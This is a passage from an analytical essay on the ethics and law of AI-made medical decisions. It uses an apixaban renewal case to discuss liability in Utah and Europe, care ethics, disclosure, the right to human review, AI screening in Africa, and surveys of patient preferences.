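| Route | Utah | European country |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence by the named prescriber | Possible, but she may deny that she owed a duty | Depends on national law |
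| Negligence by the company | Possible, because the contract preserves it | Depends on national law |
| Defective product | Possible if the court treats the software as a product | Available, with help on evidence and causation |
| Discipline of the prescriber | Waived if she only lent her name and contacted nobody | Depends on national rules |

The woman's best claim in Utah is probably that the company negligently designed a service that renewed apixaban without a kidney test. Proving the omission should be easy, since the need for monitoring is well known. Her main difficulty would be proving causation. With the illustrative figures of four and six bleeds per 1,000 patients, she would probably lose, however careless the company had been.

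A European court would probably find that the missing check was a defect. Because serious bleeding is typical of too strong a dose of a blood thinner, the court would then presume that the defect caused her injury, and the company would have to rebut this. The company could use the same figures to argue that she would probably have bled anyway, so she might still lose. But the presumption would help her, and she could get the logs more easily. The company could not rely on its terms of service or reduce what it owed her by blaming the physician.

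The European rules might also help in the harder version of the case, where the system required a kidney result and the AI misread the number, though nobody was careless. A negligence claim would probably fail, but a product claim could succeed because it doesn't require carelessness. The court would have to decide whether one misreading among thousands of correct readings makes the software less safe than patients are entitled to expect.

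## What is a patient owed when software decides?

If the woman in the apixaban case were compensated, she might still object that nobody ever looked at her request. Even if the renewal had been correct, no person would have thought about her, explained the decision or answered for it. If patients are owed these things, good outcomes are not enough, and lowering the software's error rate does not meet her objection.

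### The argument from care

Wagner (2026), in *Why care resists coding*, bases the objection on care ethics, an approach to moral philosophy that starts from people's vulnerability and dependence on one another. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Caring for a patient means responding to her needs as they change and attending to her as a particular person. It also means answering to her for how one has understood those needs.
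2. Software cannot answer to anyone. It cannot take responsibility for having misunderstood her or repair her trust afterwards.
3. Software that replaces a caregiver therefore produces something that resembles care but lacks an essential part of it.
4. If hospitals treat the resemblance as sufficient, people will gradually come to think that good care just means following the right procedure.

Wagner gives the example of a patient who goes home from hospital and receives automated messages about pain and fever. The system may catch warning signs, but no professional is there to notice what she leaves out. Wagner objects mainly to replacing professionals in this way, and accepts AI that assists clinicians who remain answerable.

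In research that Wagner cites, people found a human touch more comforting than a robot's, even when the physical sensation was identical. But Covid patients in intensive care had lower blood pressure and better oxygen levels after staff placed a glove filled with warm water in their hands. That study did not compare the glove with a real hand. Wagner concedes that we can learn little from research on touch about how medical AI performs.

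The fourth step is a prediction that nobody has yet tested directly. The first two steps are more convincing, but they do not show that a person must make every decision, since a clinic can appoint someone to answer for renewals. The argument does rule out leaving the patient with nobody who answers for the decision.

### How the relationship itself may change

Ranisch and Salloch look further ahead and consider three ways agentic AI might change what patients and physicians expect of each other.

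If software diagnoses better than physicians, a physician who doesn't use it may come to seem negligent. Patients may have to give up some privacy to get the best care, and may no longer be able to tell who is responsible for that care.

A patient may deal with a physician and several AI agents, some of them run by other organisations such as her insurer. The physician may end up explaining and vouching for the agents' decisions. Patients who are used to confident, agreeable software may also be less tolerant of a doctor who admits she is unsure.

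Some people already rate chatbots as more empathic than physicians. If this continues, they may come to see empathy as a skill that anyone or anything can perform, and to value human empathy less.

Ranisch and Salloch describe their method as informed speculation, so these are possibilities rather than findings. Whether the changes would be bad depends on why the relationship matters. Like Omeljančiuk and colleagues, they draw on Pellegrino's account of medicine but reach a more permissive conclusion. If trust and shared decision-making matter because they help people get well, changing them is acceptable when another arrangement works at least as well.

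Wagner would presumably reply that being cared for is part of what the patient came for. This seems true of only some encounters. A man renewing his blood pressure tablets mostly wants the tablets, but one who has just learned that his cancer treatment has failed may want someone to sit with him, even if it makes no difference to how long he lives.

### What only a person can give

*Limits of trust in medical AI* observes that trusting a clinician places a moral responsibility on her, while trusting an AI places it on "seemingly anyone but the AI system". However, those other people can still do much of what the patient is owed. After her bleed, the woman might want any of these:

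| What she might want | Who could give it |
|---|---|
| An explanation of the renewal | The clinic, if it kept good records |
| A correction, so that it does not happen again | The clinic and the developer |
| An apology for relying on the system | The clinic |
| Compensation | The company or its insurer |
| Recognition of what the bleed has meant to her | Probably only a person, but not necessarily the one who decided |
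| Remorse for the decision | Only a person who made it or shared in it |

An institution may be better than a physician at explaining a mistake and preventing it from happening again. A log can show exactly which data the system had, whereas a physician may not remember one renewal among thousands. The explanation should come from the log, since a language model's account of its own decision may be inaccurate. Correcting the form also protects every later patient.

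A nurse who had no part in the renewal can still give the woman recognition by listening to her for half an hour. The nurse can be sorry that it happened, but she cannot feel remorse for a decision that was not hers. The developer might feel remorse for leaving out the kidney check. If everyone did their job well and the software misread a result, nobody can feel remorse for the decision.

The lack of remorse is a real loss, but it seems a weak reason to deny someone a safe prescription renewal. Remorse is valuable partly because it leads people to do better, and a clinic can improve its service without it. Patients do not always get remorse from physicians either.

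### What she must be told

In the United States, informed consent requires a physician to disclose what would be material to a reasonable patient's decision to accept care. Mello, Char and Xu (2025), in *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools*, note that physicians do not usually mention tools such as automatic readers of heart tracings, although these affect treatment. They also caution that disclosing every AI tool would be impractical and could overwhelm patients, according to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*. Sara Gerke told Medical Economics (2025) that the law does not necessarily require disclosure in most cases. Exceptions include cases where the patient asks or the AI's role is material to a treatment decision.

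The case for telling her is much stronger when software makes the decision, because she may otherwise assume that a physician has considered her request. Most Americans also want to know. Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, found that 81% wanted to be told if AI was used to make a diagnosis, and 64% if it was used to order prescription refills. Yet 46% were not sure whether a provider had ever used AI in their care.

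Disclosure cannot make an unsafe tool acceptable, however. In *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, Spector-Bagdady and London (2025) argue that consent lets a patient choose according to her values, but that the health system is responsible for safety, effectiveness and fairness. Patients cannot assess a tool's weaknesses or make up for them. Many also face "front-door consent", in which they must accept a long form or go elsewhere. Spector-Bagdady and London would require good evidence that a tool works before asking whether patients should have a choice about it. A patient can reasonably decide whether to talk to a chatbot that screens for depression, but she usually cannot opt out of a sepsis alert built into the hospital's records.

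A notice saying "AI will review your request" would have given the woman in the apixaban case nothing to act on. A more specific notice might have protected her, such as "We cannot see your blood tests. If your kidneys have not been tested recently, call your doctor first." But a company that knows enough to write that notice could require the test.

### Whether she can really reach a person

*Preventive governance for patient-centred medical AI* holds that a right to refuse AI is "meaningful only when a clinically reasonable alternative exists". *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* advises clinicians to respect a refusal where safe and feasible, and not to penalise the patient for it. It adds that a hospital need not maintain a complete second system without AI.

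A renewal service would not need one. If it receives 10,000 requests a month, 5% of patients ask for a physician, and each review takes ten minutes, the reviews would take about 83 hours a month, roughly half of one full-time job. They would take more time if many more patients asked, but that would also suggest that patients did not want the AI.

The option to ask for a physician is of little use to a patient who can't wait for one or afford one. Utah's renewal patients may ask for a physician at any point, but if the AI answers in minutes and the physician is free in three weeks, a patient with five tablets left has little choice.

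A formal right may secure little for a patient, as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) shows. Where Article 22(3) applies to an automated decision, a patient may obtain human intervention, express her view and contest the outcome. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* points out that nobody has to act on her view, and that asking for human intervention is not the same as asking for a different decision.

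### Clinics where nobody reads the output

In some places, patients may not know that there is anything to refuse. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* describes three examples from sub-Saharan Africa:

- **Tanzania:** Software called CAD4TB reads chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis where radiologists are scarce. In an early study, its score distinguished patients with tuberculosis from those without it fairly well. If one picked a patient from each group at random, the one with tuberculosis would have the higher score about 84% of the time.
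- **Zambia:** Researchers tested software that screens for diabetic eye disease and tuberculosis. They established its accuracy, but the published studies do not generally say whether patients knew about the software or agreed to its use.
- **Ghana:** Chatbots on mobile phones ask about symptoms and advise people whether to seek care. For some users, this may be their main form of triage.

The paper proposes three minimum requirements. Patients should learn, in their own language, that a computer analysed their data. They or a clinician should be able to get a human review before the output takes effect. They should also receive an explanation they can understand. A health worker could tell patients about the computer analysis in a sentence, without a form. Where a country has no enforceable rules on AI, hospitals and ministries could write the requirements into their contracts with suppliers.

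The paper is conceptual and includes no interviews with patients. Its claims about what patients are not told seem to rest largely on what published documents leave out, so some clinics may tell patients more than the paper suggests.

Its second requirement would also protect some patients much better than others. Patients whose X-rays look suspicious go on to further tests, which may correct a false alarm. But a patient whom the software wrongly clears goes home with no reason to request a review, and there may be no radiologist to provide one. A screening programme could protect these patients better by retesting a sample of those it clears and telling everyone to come back if a cough persists.

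### When the alternative is no care

The strongest reply to the objection is that many people cannot get the attentive clinician it depends on. In a late-2025 West Health and Gallup survey, among people who used AI for health, 32% of those earning under $24,000 a year said they did so because they could not pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% of those earning $180,000 or more. Requiring a human to make every decision could leave the poorer group without any decision.

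Waiting also matters to people who can get care. *Caregiver Preferences for AI-Supported Telemedicine in Pediatric Palliative Care* used a choice experiment to predict how many caregivers of seriously ill children would use a remote service. If the service responded within six hours, predicted uptake was 97.5% with AI support and 97.4% with support from doctors and nurses. If the AI-supported service took 48 hours, predicted uptake fell to 55.0%. These results are surprising in a field where one would expect human contact to matter most. However, caregivers may accept AI support without wanting software to make the decisions.

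The reply has limits. A health system that could afford nurses cannot dismiss them and then defend its software by saying that patients have nobody else. A shortage of doctors also does not show that a particular tool does more good than harm.

### What patients accept

No study here covered the exact decision in Utah's first pilot, where an AI renews an existing drug at the same dose. In May 2026, Verasight asked 1,000 US adults which tasks they would trust only to a human (*Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare*, 2026). The share who would trust only a human was 62.9% for adjusting medicines, 53.3% for saying whether a medicine is necessary, and 31.8% for dietary advice. A renewal is a smaller decision than an adjustment, but it assumes that the medicine is still necessary.

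Forced-choice experiments reveal more about what people would trade. For *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues asked 3,000 US adults to imagine visiting a clinic where an AI diagnoses a rash. Each person saw six pairs of visits that differed in several ways and chose one visit from each pair. Having a clinician present made people 18.4 percentage points more likely to choose a visit. Compared with an AI worse than a general practitioner, an equally good AI made them 19.1 points more likely to choose it, and an AI better than a specialist made them 32.5 points more likely.

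Bracic and colleagues conclude that performance mattered most, but that conclusion depends partly on including a poor AI in the comparison. Improving the AI from a general practitioner's level to better than a specialist's added only 13.4 points, less than having a clinician present did.

Pearce, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, asked 802 Australians to choose between screening programmes ten times. On average, participants would accept AI in place of one of the two radiologists if results came 10 days sooner. They would want results 21 days sooner if AI alone cleared the lowest-risk scans, and the published estimates imply nearly 40 days sooner if it read every scan. Results currently take about two weeks, so faster results could not make up for either of the last two arrangements. But participants were sharply divided. About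 40% cared mainly about accuracy and had no clear objection to AI alone, while 42% were strongly against it.

People may also value a human for reasons other than accuracy. In *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality*, patients discussing surgery would rather have a doctor with less accurate information than an AI with better information and no doctor.

Patients may trust a doctor's recommendation less when she uses AI. Rossi, Shamnath and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,185 US adults in mid-2024 for *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*. The odds that people trusted rather than distrusted a recommendation were 41% lower when the doctor used AI than when she used a simple risk calculator. The odds that they intended to follow it were only 16% lower. Participants had read that AI cannot always explain its predictions, which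 may have contributed to the lower odds.

All these choices were hypothetical, and many of the answers predate current systems. Preferences also do not settle what a patient is owed. Even if most people would accept an AI's decision, those who would not still have a claim to a human alternative where one is feasible.

### Where the objection is strongest

The objection is weakest for a routine renewal, provided the system is safe, the patient knows what it does, and she can reach a person in time. Even then, she should see a clinician now and then to discuss whether she still wants to take the drug.

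This argument is stronger when a drug is new or its dose must change, because the right choice may depend on which side effects the patient is willing to live with. Software could ask her, but she may not know until she has talked it over with someone.

The case for involving a doctor is strongest when the decision is irreversible and the people affected need someone to share responsibility for it, as with withdrawing treatment from the unconscious man on a ventilator. Compensation would mean little to his children. A doctor should make the recommendation and be in the room when the children hear it.
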